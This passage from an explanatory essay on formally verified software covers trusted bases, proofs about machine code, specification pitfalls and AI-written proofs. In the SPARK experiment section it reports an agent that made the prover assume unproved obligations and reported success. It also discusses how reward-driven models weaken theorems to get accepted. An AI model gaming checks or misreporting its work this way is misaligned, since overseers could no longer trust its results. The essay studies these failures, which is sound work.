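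If a theorem had still held with the bug in place, its specification would have been too weak, like the statement that an average lies between its two inputs. Two bugs are a small sample, though, and the team knew about both in advance. The test also does not cover the computational theorems. The proofs uncovered no new vulnerabilities in the current code, according to a *WIRED* article that the security expert Bruce Schneier quotes (Schneier (2026), *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*).

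### Trusting a processor model instead of a compiler

Leip argues that verifying binaries greatly reduces the trusted base, because the compiler no longer has to be trusted and a complete model of a processor is simpler than a complete model of a programming language. The processor model also works for programs in any language, including hand-written machine code. People have to check it only once and can then use it for many programs.

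The processor model is smaller than the compiler, since LLVM alone has millions of lines of code. However, developers have used LLVM on an enormous number of programs and reported many of its bugs, while the models in these projects are new. An error in a model could also affect every proof that relies on the faulty rule.

Engineers usually validate a processor model by testing it against real hardware. They load the same values into a chip's registers and into the model, execute one instruction in each, and compare the results. SymCrypt's verifiers test their models of processor instructions this way. Such tests cannot cover every case. An instruction that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, which would take almost 600 years to test at a billion per second, so testers concentrate on extreme values and rare combinations.

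Official definitions provide a second check. Arm publishes a machine-readable description of its instructions, and the organisation behind RISC-V has adopted a formal model as a reference. A verifier can import such a definition or compare a new model with it. But a chip may not behave as its manual describes. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely discovered that Intel's Pentium processor returned slightly wrong results for some divisions, an error that a proof based on the manual would not have revealed.

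The operating system is harder to model than the processor because the results it returns depend on the rest of the computer. When a program reads a file, Linux may return all of the requested data, part of it or an error. A good model includes every result that the real system could return. If it leaves one out, as Zellic's does for refused memory requests, the theorem does not cover programs that receive that result.

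### Why a RISC-V proof does not cover an x86 build

Processors can behave differently even when they run the same source code. Division by zero, which C leaves undefined, has a different result on each of the processors in the three projects:

| Processor | Project | Result of dividing 7 by 0 |
|---|---|---|
| RISC-V | Anthropic and Theorem | −1, and the program continues |
| AArch64 | Google DeepMind | 0, and the program continues |
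| x86 | Zellic and V12 | An exception, after which Linux normally stops the program |

Suppose a library computes the average of a list by dividing the sum by the length, without checking for an empty list. Given an empty list, the x86 version would crash. Unless the compiler had added a check, the RISC-V version would instead return a meaningless −1 and continue, so a theorem that it never crashes could be true.

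The problem can occur even when both compilers are correct and the RISC-V version performs no undefined operation. On Linux, C compilers normally treat the type `char` as unsigned for RISC-V and signed for x86, so the byte 233 is 233 on RISC-V and −23 on x86. If a program uses this value as an index into a table of 256 entries, the RISC-V version reads a valid entry and the x86 version reads memory before the start of the table.

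The theorems about 239 entry points don't cover the versions that most people run. They are still useful evidence about those versions, because many bugs in the source affect every processor, and a fix to the source applies to all of them.

### Why every build needs its own proof

A new version of a compiler can change a binary even if the source hasn't changed. It might produce `addw a0, a1, a0` in place of `addw a0, a0, a1`. The sum is the same, but the instruction is now encoded as 0x00A5853B, so the old theorem is about a different program. In a large program, a small change can also move thousands of later instructions to new addresses.

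AI agents could repair the old proof, as they do for lean-zip, which may take much less work than starting again. Developers would still have to repair it for every release, every processor and every choice of compiler settings. Users would also need to know that their file is the one in the theorem. They can compare the two byte by byte, but if they compile the program themselves, the bytes will match only if the developers have made the build reproducible.

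Leroy showed that a proof about the source carries over to each binary that a verified compiler such as CompCert produces, so the proof does not have to be repeated for each one. However, developers must use that compiler, which for CompCert means writing in C and usually accepting slower programs than the most widely used compilers produce. Proofs about binaries don't refer to the compiler, so they work with any compiler.

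### What remains trusted

Someone who relies on a theorem about a binary has to trust the following:

- The specification, including the choice of entry points or test program.
- The semantics of the processor, and the model of the operating system.
- The program that reads the binary into the proof assistant.
- The kernel of Rocq or Lean, and any axioms.
- The real operating system and hardware, which must behave as the models say.

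A proof about compiled machine code removes the need to trust the compiler or any runtime that the binary contains. A proof about a compiled copy of lean-zip would have had to cover the faulty addition in Lean's runtime.

A proof based on the semantics in the example would still not cover timing, because that semantics defines the values an instruction produces but not how long the instruction takes.

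### What translated source still offers

A proof about a binary leaves the source code in its original language. After Anthropic and Theorem's work, a C library has fewer bugs but is still written in C, so a later edit can introduce a new memory error. The existing proof won't prevent this because it applies only to the old binary. In safe Rust, the compiler checks for most such errors each time the code is compiled, without a new proof.

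People also read source code when they repair a program or add a feature. If a company wants to replace code that few of its programmers understand, translating it into a newer language helps, provided the result is readable, but even a strong theorem about the old binary does not.

Theorems about source code also apply to more platforms than theorems about machine code. Microsoft's proofs about SymCrypt concern Rust code, so for the parts that do not depend on a particular processor, the same theorem applies to every platform. In exchange, users have to trust Aeneas and the Rust compiler.

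Developers can use both methods on the same program. libsignal is written mainly in Rust, so its programmers have memory-safe source to maintain. DeepMind's theorems cover one binary built from that source. A company could also have an AI model translate its C code into Rust and then prove that the compiled binary meets a specification. The company would not need to trust the AI translator or the compiler for that binary, but it would have to repeat or repair the proof for each new release.

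## How a wrong translation can pass the proof checker

Taking the compiler out of the trusted base still leaves a theorem and a set of definitions, and a proof checker cannot tell whether they are the right ones. Apart from kernel bugs like the one de Moura described in August, a checked translation can be wrong in five ways:

| What is wrong | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| The theorem is weaker than intended | lean-zip's round-trip theorem allows a compressor that compresses nothing | Test whether a program with a known bug would also satisfy the theorem |
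| A definition does not mean what its name suggests | "Sorted" compares only some of the neighbours in a list | Read the definitions and try them on examples |
| The proof uses an added axiom or is unfinished | An imported lemma contains `sorry` | List the axioms and compare them with the permitted ones |
| The semantics differs from the real language | Division rounds down instead of towards zero | Run the same inputs through the semantics and the real compiler or processor |
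| No theorem covers the code | lean-zip's archive parser | Record which functions the theorems cover, and fuzz the others |

### Theorems with impossible conditions

A theorem can be weak because its conclusion requires little, or because its conditions exclude the cases that matter. In the extreme case, nothing meets the conditions. Tolmach and Klaus take an example from FaithformBench, a test of models that translate mathematics into Lean. One model received the deliberately wrong claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The right answer is 45, because 3^(x+2) is nine times 3^x. The model declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the theorem has no counterexample and Lean can prove it. All the specially trained models tested on FaithformBench made silent corrections of this kind, and the models that were best at translating correct statements made them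 most often.

The same mistake in software would be a proof that a function never crashes on valid input when no input meets the definition of "valid". Showing one input that meets the definition rules this out. People can test whether the conclusion is strong enough by putting an old bug back and seeing whether the theorem becomes false, as Google DeepMind did with Signal.

A second AI model is not a reliable reviewer. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study of specifications that language models wrote for Verus, a verification tool for Rust. Some specifications left out conditions on the input, some accepted wrong outputs, and others rejected correct ones. Models that judged the specifications missed a quarter of these failures.

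### Definitions behind the statement

The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example of a misleading definition on the Xena blog. An obvious way to write Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean is "for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, a^n + b^n ≠ c^n". This statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a statement, but would reject any attempted proof.

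A failed proof can therefore reveal a mistake that makes a theorem false, but not one that makes the theorem easier to prove. Suppose a library defines a list as sorted if its first two items are in order, its next two items are in order, and so on. Then [3, 5, 1, 2] counts as sorted, and a faulty sorting function that returns it can pass the proof checker. Someone who reads only the theorem, "the result of `sort` is sorted", will see nothing wrong. Trying the definition on a few lists would expose the mistake. So would trying to prove that any collection of numbers has only one sorted order, because [1, 2, 3, 5] also counts as sorted.

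Reading the definitions can be a large job. Buzzard describes a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, that relies on over 10,000 lines beyond Lean's main library. In an AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked the definitions of the hardest groups. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that it has been proved. This is reasonable for a famous theorem, since a random slip in the definitions would probably make the statement false. A proof is weaker evidence in software, where an AI model may write the program and the definitions together and adjust one to suit the other.

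### Axioms and unfinished proofs

The Lean Language Reference describes four checks, each stronger than the one before:

1. Two blue ticks beside a theorem in the editor mean that the kernel has accepted its proof. They appear even if the proof relies on another theorem that is unfinished.
2. The command `#print axioms` lists everything the theorem assumes, including in the theorems it relies on. The name `sorryAx` in the list reveals a missing piece of proof.
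3. The tool lean4checker reads the stored proofs and runs them through the kernel again, which catches theorems that reached the files without a check.
4. With comparator, a person writes the intended theorem in a trusted file. The tool builds the AI's proof in a sandbox, then checks outside the sandbox that it proves that same theorem.

The current Lean Language Reference recommends always using the comparator tool if there is any chance that a proof attempt is not honest. It calls an attempt honest if its author wants a valid proof, even if the attempt contains mistakes. The user gives comparator a trusted file and, according to the tool's page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, a list of permitted axioms. The main remaining risk is a mistake in the trusted file.

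An extra axiom is sometimes justified, for example when an important earlier result is too hard to prove in Lean. But in a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) estimated, as a rule of thumb, that each extra axiom makes a proof "twice as hard to trust".

The list of axioms a theorem uses can change even if its proof does not. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports that a one-line theorem about even numbers used two of the three standard axioms in Lean 4.35.0 and all three in Lean 4.36.0. The newer version used a different library proof of the same intermediate fact. The change was harmless, but it shows why a published list of axioms should name the Lean version.

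The program that reports the verdict also needs a test. Kirsch describes a system that searched a proof checker's output for the word "VERIFIED". The checker reported a failure as "NOT VERIFIED", which contains the same word, so every proof passed. The mistake became apparent when the system accepted a deliberately false proof.

### Models of the wrong program

An AI model asked to describe a program in Lean or a similar language may describe a different program. According to Tolmach and Klaus, researchers asked Claude for a formal model of how the database Etcd implements Raft, a method that lets several servers agree on a shared record. Claude returned essentially the version in the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Across the leading models, such descriptions scored nearly 100% for syntax but about 46% for agreement with the real code.

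Running the program and its translation side by side catches many such errors, but misses any that both share. Kirsch's system, hurdy-gurdy, translates programs into formats that automatic solvers can read. It runs the original and the translation in two interpreters and compares them step by step. At one point, both the interpreter for RISC-V programs and the translator treated the multiply instruction as addition. Given 3 and 4, the original and the translation both returned 7, so the comparison passed. A manual audit found the error.

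Kirsch then planted six misreadings of this kind on both sides, and the comparison missed all six. A second translator, based on the official formal model of RISC-V instead of the written manual, exposed four of them. A simulator generated from the official model exposed all six, but only after the tests were improved. One misreading, which confused signed and unsigned comparison, went undetected at first because no test compared a negative number with a positive one. Tests of a semantics need inputs for which the right and wrong readings give different results, like −3 and 0 in the `average` example.

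### Why an AI author makes these errors likelier

People make all these mistakes too, but they usually want the theorem for its own sake. A model in training gets a reward when the checker accepts its proof, and training makes whatever led to the reward more likely. If a bug in the program makes the intended theorem false, the model can't get the reward by trying to prove that theorem, but it can get it by proving a weaker one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) warn in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that an AI translating mathematics into Lean could very easily change the meaning to get its code accepted.

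Repeated attempts produce the same effect without any intention to cheat. Suppose the program has a bug, and that in each attempt the model has a 2% chance of misstating the theorem in a way that makes it provable. The chance that at least one of n attempts passes is:

```
1 − 0.98ⁿ
```

For 100 attempts, this probability is about 87%, and every attempt that passes has proved the wrong theorem. The 2% is only an illustration. Whatever the true rate, misstating the theorem no longer helps an attempt pass if a person or a fixed tool states it before the model begins, as with comparator or lf-lean's rocq-dove.

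Readers also have less reason to assume that an AI author's theorems are not trivial. Keles points out that people made this assumption when researchers announced a verified compiler or operating-system kernel, because the work was slow, the researchers' reputations depended on it, and reviewers and users went over the results for years. Keles guesses that AI has increased the amount of "formally verified" software perhaps a thousandfold, which is far more than anyone can review so closely.

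### An experiment with 49,280 proved statements

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a large test of what proofs miss. AI agents wrote security software in SPARK, a subset of the Ada programming language designed for verification. The software includes encryption algorithms, code for secure network connections, and a messaging client. A tool called GNATprove turns each SPARK program into small statements called proof obligations, which automatic solvers try to prove. SPARK has no small kernel like Lean's, so users have to trust GNATprove and its solvers.

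The agents repeatedly wrote code and tests, ran GNATprove, and repaired whatever failed. Other checks compared the output with official test data, connected the software to independent programs such as OpenSSH, and looked for timing differences that could reveal secrets. Philipp supervised but wrote no code or proofs for the agents. The first agent used GPT-5.5 and a later one used Claude Opus 4.8, with no visible change in quality.

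The collection has 77,700 lines of code, and GNATprove proved all 49,280 obligations. A person wrote one component, a hash map with 1,800 lines and 5,039 obligations, so the agents' share is about 75,900 lines and 44,241 obligations. Most of the proofs rule out run-time errors (overflows, reads of uninitialised data and access outside an array). Proofs that the code computes the right result exist only for the hash functions, the AES cipher, the key-exchange function X25519, the hash map and some parsing code.

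Serious defects survived in code that had only the weaker proofs. One was in FrodoKEM, the alternative to ML-KEM. Stronger versions of FrodoKEM pack more bits of the message into each number, but the agent's code always packed two, which is right only for the weakest version. Packing two bits never causes an overflow, so the code met every proof obligation. It also passed the official tests for the weakest version, and only the test data for the stronger versions exposed the mistake.

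The other defect was in SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. Both sides compute each encryption key by joining four pieces of data and applying a hash function:

```
standard:      hash(K, H, X, session id)
agent's code:  hash(K, X, H, session id)
```

K is the shared secret, H is a fingerprint of the connection's opening messages, and X is a letter that differs for each key. With H and X swapped, the code still ran without errors, and the opening exchange succeeded because it does not use these keys. But the first encrypted message to OpenSSH failed. A test between two copies of the agent's software would probably have passed, since both would have made the same swap.

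Philipp writes that neither defect was "reachable by proof", but that is true only of the proofs the agent attempted. A theorem stating that the key equals the formula in the standard would have been false, and trying to prove it would have exposed the swap. But the agent wrote both the code and the specifications, so if it had misread the standard, it could have put the same swap into the theorem. Philipp proposes that standards bodies publish their standards in a form that a proof tool can read.

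The agents also evaded the checks. While working on ML-KEM, an agent could not prove some obligations, so it made GNATprove assume them and reported success. Philipp found this during review and forbade it. Agents then marked many pieces of code as outside the proof. Philipp could not ban this completely, because code that handles network connections has to stay outside the proof, so a person has to review each exclusion, much like an added axiom in Lean.

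Even with these failures, the method saved a lot of working time. Translating FrodoKEM took about six hours of supervision, while a junior developer had needed about six weeks for a comparable version. Philipp calculates that the method reduced working time by a factor of roughly 40, or 20 with the preparation included, but stresses that this is a single comparison.

### Four questions about AI-written Lean

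In November 2026 Buzzard proposed four questions to ask before believing that a theorem is correct because Lean has checked it. They can be adapted to verified translations:

| Buzzard's question | The same question for software |
|---|---|
| Does the Lean statement match the informal one? | Does the theorem guarantee the behaviour that users expect, with a realistic semantics? |
| Does the code compile? | Can an outsider rebuild both the proof and the program from the same version of the source? |
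| Does the code prove the theorem as stated? | Does it prove the theorem about the real program, without extra axioms? |
| Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel? | Do other kernels accept the proof, and could a compiler or runtime bug affect the program? |

Anyone checking verified software also has to ask which code no theorem covers. Mathematics has a similar problem. Buzzard looked at the mathematical results that OpenAI published in October. Of the 290 that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper presents a proof of Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered these main theorems, but a reader who saw Lean code beside a paper could easily have assumed that Lean had checked the main result.

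Artificial Wasteland, a website written by an AI model, applied Buzzard's questions to the 26 Lean files behind its own pages. Under the newest version of Lean, two files no longer compiled and eight theorems used an axiom that the site claimed they didn't use. After repairs, six kernel checks accepted every file. But a comparison of the pages with the formal statements found 13 passages that claimed more than the files proved, and the site listed 20 more possible mismatches for later. In most of those 20, a file proved something about its own definition, while the page described the real thing the definition stood for. AI agents made the comparison, so they may have missed other mismatches.

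### Grading the support for a translation

"Verified" can mean anything from a passed test to a theorem about every program. Kirsch proposes a finer scale, with one of five grades for each translation step:

| Grade | Evidence | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | None | Nothing |
| Reproducible | The same input always gives the same output | Nothing about meaning |
| Checked | The original and the translation behaved alike when run | The runs compared |
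| Predicted | The output follows from published rules | Every supported program, if the rules are right |
| Proved | An independent program has checked a certificate | Whatever the certificate covers |

A chain of translations guarantees no more than its weakest step does. In one of Kirsch's chains, the compiler GCC turns a C program into RISC-V instructions, and two further steps turn these into formats for solvers. The later steps are graded "checked" and "predicted", but GCC's step is only "reproducible". The chain therefore guarantees nothing about the meaning of the C program, and Kirsch's guarantee begins at the compiled binary.

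By the same rule, the guarantee for SymCrypt's Rust code is no stronger than the evidence that Charon and Aeneas are correct. R2C2's guarantee is no stronger than the evidence that Clang read the C source correctly.

A second, independent chain of translations can add evidence that the first is correct. If the two chains give different answers, at least one is wrong, but they can also agree because both contain the same mistake.

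Kirsch also distinguishes between a solver's two possible answers. If the solver reports that some input causes a failure, anyone can check this by running the original program on that input, without trusting any of the translators. A report that no input causes a failure can't be checked this way, so every step in the chain has to be right. Keles similarly says that people can check bug reports for themselves, while a proof covers all inputs and a mistake in any trusted definition can undermine it.

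The grades are also claims that somebody has to check. One of Kirsch's "predicted" translators was wrong on programs it was supposed to handle until a test exposed the error. AI agents wrote all of hurdy-gurdy, and nobody reviewed its code for meaning. Kirsch lists 24 defects in its history, and nobody knows how many remain. The system's cross-checks caught 15 of the 24, and audits of its own tests caught seven.

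### The dispute over specifications

Tolmach and Klaus argue that proofs are becoming easier to produce, so the difficult part of verification is now the specification and the model of the program. Before a prover can start on a queue that several processes share, somebody must decide whether items have to leave in the order they arrived and whether the computer may run out of memory. *Asking the Right Question* (2026), an essay on using proofs to supervise AI, similarly concludes that the job left for people is to check that the formal statement is the intended theorem.

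In December 2025, Keles had already questioned the promise that an engineer could describe a program in words and receive code they could fully trust. Keles now wants people to stop using the term "formally verified software" and to say which properties of which program they have verified.

Specification was already difficult before AI began writing proofs. Rozier (2016) called it "arguably the biggest bottleneck" in verifying aerospace systems. AI has since removed most of the work of writing proofs, which was the other large burden.

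A translation already has a specification, which is the source program. lf-lean is the clearest example, since rocq-dove generated its theorems from the source. A program is also a more precise starting point than English. Translating mathematical prose faithfully into Lean requires resolving its ambiguities, and Bastounis and colleagues prove that this is harder than any problem an algorithm can solve. They also find that the Lean version of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof does not correspond to the written one. The Lean theorem can still be true, but checking it provides no evidence for the written argument. A program in a language with a formal semantics has no such ambiguity, although proving two programs equivalent can still be hard.

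This reply works if the old program does what its users want, its behaviour is defined on every input that matters, and the new program should do the same. People still have to review the semantics of both languages and decide what counts as the same behaviour. For example, a translation can satisfy an equivalence theorem that compares only results and still run a thousand times slower. Kirsch makes the decision about what counts explicit by listing, for each translator, which parts of a program's state it must preserve.

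Bugs in the source are the most obvious exception, because a faithful translation keeps them. Ruling them out takes a separate specification.

Undefined behaviour leaves gaps in the specification. In C, dividing the lowest 32-bit integer, −2,147,483,648, by −1 is undefined because the result is one more than the highest 32-bit integer, but RISC-V processors return a defined result. Kirsch's system flagged a disagreement of this kind between the C program and the processor, although no translator was at fault. If users rely on what the old compiled program did, people have to add that behaviour to the specification by hand.

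A company may also want the new program to behave differently. Suppose an old billing program stores years as two digits and goes wrong for dates after 1999. The translation should match it for earlier dates and follow a new specification for later ones:

```
for every input x:
  if changed(x):  new(x) meets the new specification
  otherwise:      new(x) = old(x)
```

Here `changed(x)` means that x contains a date after 1999. People have to write a specification only for those inputs, because the old program serves as the specification for the rest. They also have to review the definition of `changed`, because if a model defined it as true for every input, the theorem would not require the new program to match the old one on any input.

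## How the size of the trusted base has changed

The number of trusted lines is only one measure of a trusted base, because a one-line definition like `changed` can undo a guarantee, while a compiler with millions of lines may never cause a problem. Other measures are the number of components in which a single fault could break the guarantee, and how much someone has to read and understand before relying on it. Some projects from 2026 depend on fewer trusted lines and components than the best-known verified software from before AI translation, but they leave people with more to read. AI has made much longer proofs practical, but whether a longer proof shrinks the trusted base depends on what it proves.

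### When the measures disagree

A developer who wants to guarantee the results of the repaired `average` function can either prove a theorem about the Lean function and then compile the function, or compile it first and prove a theorem about the machine code. The line counts below are invented and exclude the runtime, the operating system and the hardware.

| | Proof about the Lean function | Proof about the machine code |
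|---|---|---|
| Specification | 20 | 40 |
| Kernel | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Compilers | 2,000,000 | none |
| Processor semantics | none | 10,000 |
| Program that reads the binary | none | 1,000 |
| Total trusted lines | 2,005,020 | 16,040 |
| Trusted components | 3 | 4 |
| New text that somebody should read | 20 | 11,040 |

Proving the theorem about the machine code removes the compilers from the trusted base, which cuts the trusted text by more than 99%. However, it adds a new processor semantics, which someone has to read and test. This increases the amount to be read from 20 lines to 11,040, because the compilers have a long record of use and were trusted without being read.

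None of these measures is the same as risk. If component i has a probability pᵢ of containing a fault that matters, and the faults are independent, then

```
P(guarantee fails) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)
```

A compiler with p = 0.1% adds less risk than a new processor model with p = 1%, even if the compiler is 200 times as long. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but by the formula, a smaller trusted base can be riskier than a larger one.

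The boundary of the trusted base can also be arbitrary. Monniaux and Boulmé give the example of integer division in CompCert. If the processor has a division instruction, CompCert's users trust it. If a library routine does the division, they trust the routine. But if CompCert itself replaces the division with simpler instructions, its developers must prove that the replacement is right.

### CompCert and seL4 before AI translation

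The first verified version of CompCert took about three person-years of work, spread over five years. According to Leroy's 2009 article, 14% of its 42,000 lines of Rocq were the compiler, 10% defined the languages involved and 76% were proof, or about five lines of proof for each line of compiler.

Kleppmann reports that in 2009 the operating-system kernel seL4 had 8,700 lines of C, and that proving it correct took 200,000 lines of Isabelle and 20 person-years. Each line of C therefore needed 23 lines of proof and half a person-day of work. The proof still assumed that the C compiler, the hardware, some hand-written assembly code and the startup code were correct.

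CompCert's trusted base is better documented. Monniaux and Six list its parts in *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021), and Monniaux and Boulmé later examined which of them had caused errors:

| Trusted part | Bugs that Monniaux and Boulmé report |
|---|---|
| Rocq's logic and kernel, and the axioms | None that affected CompCert |
| The tool that turns Rocq code into OCaml, and OCaml's compiler and runtime | None that affected CompCert |
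| The definition of C, and the unverified parts of the front end | A few, in rarely used corners of the language |
| The definition of each processor's assembly language | A few subtle ones |
| The code that expands and prints assembly instructions | Most of the bugs |
| The assembler and linker | None |
| Compatibility with the C library and with code from other compilers | None, though CompCert assumes that memory never runs out |

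One front-end bug appeared in a program with two arrays called `t`, one with three bytes and one with four. CompCert used the size of the wrong one and made a third array too short. The bugs in the final stage were just as ordinary. In a version of CompCert for one type of processor, the verified part chose the instruction "nand", but the unverified printing code wrote "and", which gives the opposite result. Another bug, in the code for copying blocks of memory, silently produced wrong programs on four types of processor.

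Monniaux and Boulmé found no bugs in the verified parts. They also observe that researchers pay much attention to removing axioms and the OCaml conversion, though neither had caused any known errors. In their view, simple, systematic tests of the printing code would have improved reliability more.

In 2011, Xuejun Yang, John Regehr and others at the University of Utah had already found the same pattern using Csmith, a program they built to generate random C programs whose behaviour the C standard defines. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. If the results differed, at least one compiler was wrong. They reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of GCC, LLVM and other compilers. In CompCert, they found errors only in the unverified parts, and none in the verified passes after about six years of processor time. Fuzzing lean-zip in 2026 similarly found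 one bug in an unverified parser and one in the runtime.

These results are good evidence that proofs work where they apply. They also mean that a trusted base of a given size is safer if people test it well.

### From AlphaVerus to the projects of 2026

In December 2024 Pranjal Aggarwal, Bryan Parno and Sean Welleck of Carnegie Mellon University published AlphaVerus, an early AI system for translating verified programs. It translated programs from Dafny, a language with built-in verification, into Rust with specifications and proofs for Verus. A language model proposed translations, repaired them using Verus's error messages, and then learned from the ones that passed.

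A model could pass verification by weakening the specification, so AlphaVerus also filtered its translations. One language model compared the translated specification with the original, and another tried to satisfy the translated one with a trivial program. These checks caught many bad translations, but anyone relying on the rest had to trust the language models' judgement. They also had to trust Verus and the automatic solver it uses, because Verus has no small kernel like Lean's.

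Proof writing then improved quickly. When researchers released Verina, a benchmark of programming tasks in Lean, in 2025, the best model proved fewer than 5% of the theorems in a single attempt. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* reports that the company's own system, Aleph, scored 100% on Verina and that Harmonic's prover, Aristotle, scored 96.8%. On a benchmark of 100 tasks from real software verification, Aleph scored 94%, Aristotle 69% and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 65%.

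The rise in Verina scores did not shrink the trusted base. Stronger models find more proofs, but every proof still depends on the theorem statement, the definitions and Lean's kernel, whichever model wrote it.

Agents also do better when they can write the program themselves. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark of whole software projects, compares agents that write both the code and the proof with agents that must prove theorems about a fixed program. In five cases, agents proved all 250 specifications when they could write the code, but only 201 when the program was fixed. Some replaced a hand-written sorting function with one from Lean's standard library, which already has the necessary proofs. In another project, however, Claude Opus 4.8 proved 116 of 127 specifications for the fixed program but none for its own, because it left three functions unwritten and the project did not compile.

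The fixed version is closer to translating existing software, where the source determines what the new program must do. A new implementation may be easier to prove correct, but its users then depend on tests to establish that it can replace the old program, as they do with lean-zip.

By the end of 2026, AI models had proved that translations were equivalent to their sources (lf-lean) and that Rust programs refine C programs (R2C2). They had also written and verified a new library (lean-zip), verified production code (SymCrypt), made a proof checker by translating an existing one (con-ron), and proved security properties of machine code for Signal.

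### The cases side by side

The table applies the seven-item inventory to these projects and to the two older ones. "Trusted" means a fault in the component could break the guarantee. "Proved" means a proof covers the component itself, and "absent" means the guarantee does not depend on it. "Duplicated" means two different versions would have to fail together to break the guarantee. Every row assumes that somebody runs the resulting program, except the row for lf-lean, whose theorems compare definitions.

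| Case | Specification | Semantics | Translation or import tools | Kernel and axioms | Compiler | Runtime | Operating system and hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert, 2009 | Trusted | Trusted, at most 4,200 lines | Trusted | Trusted | Main part proved, rest trusted | Trusted | Trusted |
| seL4, 2009 | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted | Assembly and start-up code trusted | Hardware trusted |
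| lf-lean | Trusted | Absent | Trusted | Trusted | Absent | Absent | Trusted |
| R2C2 | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted, 8 library axioms | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted |
| lean-zip | Trusted | Absent | Absent | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted |
| SymCrypt | Trusted, 2,827 lines | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted |
| con-leche with con-ron | Trusted | Absent for con-leche | Exporter trusted | Proved | Duplicated | Duplicated | Trusted |
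| Signal | Trusted, 26,000 lines including semantics | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted | Absent | Proved where the binary contains it | Trusted |

R2C2 and SymCrypt have a trusted component in every column, as seL4 did in 2009. The pair con-leche and con-ron has trusted components in only three, the fewest of any case, because a proof covers the checking algorithm and a bug in one compiler or runtime is not enough to break the guarantee. lf-lean has them in four, partly because nobody has to run the translated textbook. lean-zip needs no separate semantics or import tool because the kernel works directly with the program's Lean definition.

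The entry "Proved" for con-leche holds only if the official Lean kernel correctly accepted the consistency proof and if the set theory that the proof relies on is consistent.

De Moura wants a proof checker to be a few thousand lines long, while LLVM has millions of lines. Removing LLVM from the trusted base therefore removes roughly a thousand times as much code as removing the kernel would. That ratio overstates the benefit, because compiling any one program uses only part of LLVM. Size also doesn't reliably predict where problems will occur. In the summer of 2026, people used bugs in Lean's small kernel to get a proof of `False` accepted.

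### Proof lines per trusted line

The figures that Chaudhuri and colleagues give for Signal work out at 250 lines of proof for each trusted line, a much higher ratio than for CompCert or SymCrypt:

| Project | Lines of proof | Trusted lines counted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert, first version | 31,900 | 4,200 | 8 |
| SymCrypt | 124,777 | 2,827 | 44 |
| Signal | 6,500,000 | 26,000 | 250 |

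The ratio rose because the proofs became longer. The trusted text did not shrink, and for Signal it is about six times as long as all of CompCert's language definitions. A high ratio helps reviewers, who can skip 250 lines for every one they have to read. But an AI model could double the ratio without strengthening the guarantee by writing the same proof in twice as many lines.

The projects also count different things. CompCert's 4,200 lines include definitions of intermediate languages, which users do not have to trust, but exclude its unverified OCaml code. SymCrypt's 2,827 lines include only specifications, not Charon, Aeneas or the hand-written models. None of the three totals includes a proof checker or an operating system. The choice of proof assistant also affects the count. CompCert's main part has 149,038 lines in Rocq, and the AI-written port described by Wang and colleagues has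 391,963 in Lean.

The ratio of proof to program shows no clear trend. It was about 5 for CompCert and 23 for seL4, and it is about 7 for SymCrypt and 36 for lf-lean. But verification has become cheaper. Each line of seL4 took half a person-day to verify, while Ho and colleagues put the cost for SymCrypt at a few dollars per line. The proofs about Signal took four weeks.

### What has left the trusted base and what has entered it

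Three things have left the trusted base in at least one project:

- The compiler, along with any runtime inside the binary, in the proofs about machine code.
- Programming mistakes in the proof checker's algorithm, in con-leche.
- The judgement of an AI model about whether a translation is faithful. AlphaVerus relied on it, while lf-lean and R2C2 require a proof.

Some projects still rely on AI judgement. In R2C2, an agent decides which C argument corresponds to which Rust argument. In the CompCert port, AI reviewers compared the Lean definitions with the Rocq ones, and no theorem connects the two sets of definitions.

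The trusted base has also gained other components. Proofs about machine code need models of the processor and operating system, and R2C2 needs a semantics of LLVM IR. lf-lean depends on tools that translate definitions from Lean into Rocq, and SymCrypt depends on Charon, Aeneas and models of library functions. Because AI models may cheat, people must also trust the software that compares a finished proof with the approved theorem. This check was less necessary when experts wrote all the proofs by hand.

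Lean's proof checkers, and the compilers and runtimes they rely on, have been duplicated more than removed. con-leche and con-ron are the clearest example. Duplication reduces the risk but increases the amount of trusted code, although a fault in the added code cannot break the guarantee by itself.

The specification and the hardware remain in the trusted base of every project. The operating system does too, except in the case of seL4, which is itself the core of an operating system.

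### What AI changed and what better tools changed

The port of CompCert to Lean is the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because AI agents translated a verified program whose trusted base was already known. The work took six weeks. Of the 1,071 messages that its one human expert sent to the agents, only three gave technical direction. Yet Wang and colleagues conclude that "most of the trusted base stays the same". They describe three differences:

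- Lean's kernel and three axioms replace Rocq's kernel and four axioms.
- Lean's compiler, a C compiler and Lean's runtime replace the conversion to OCaml and OCaml's own compiler and runtime.
- The port needs an extra, unverified program to pass data between the Lean code and the parts of CompCert that are still in OCaml.

The trusted base therefore gained a component. The port also depends on its Lean definitions of C and assembly matching the Rocq ones. To look for errors, Wang and colleagues compiled 18,807 programs with both compilers at the higher optimisation setting and found identical intermediate code after each of nine stages. This comparison tests the compiler but not the definitions in its theorem, which only the audits covered.

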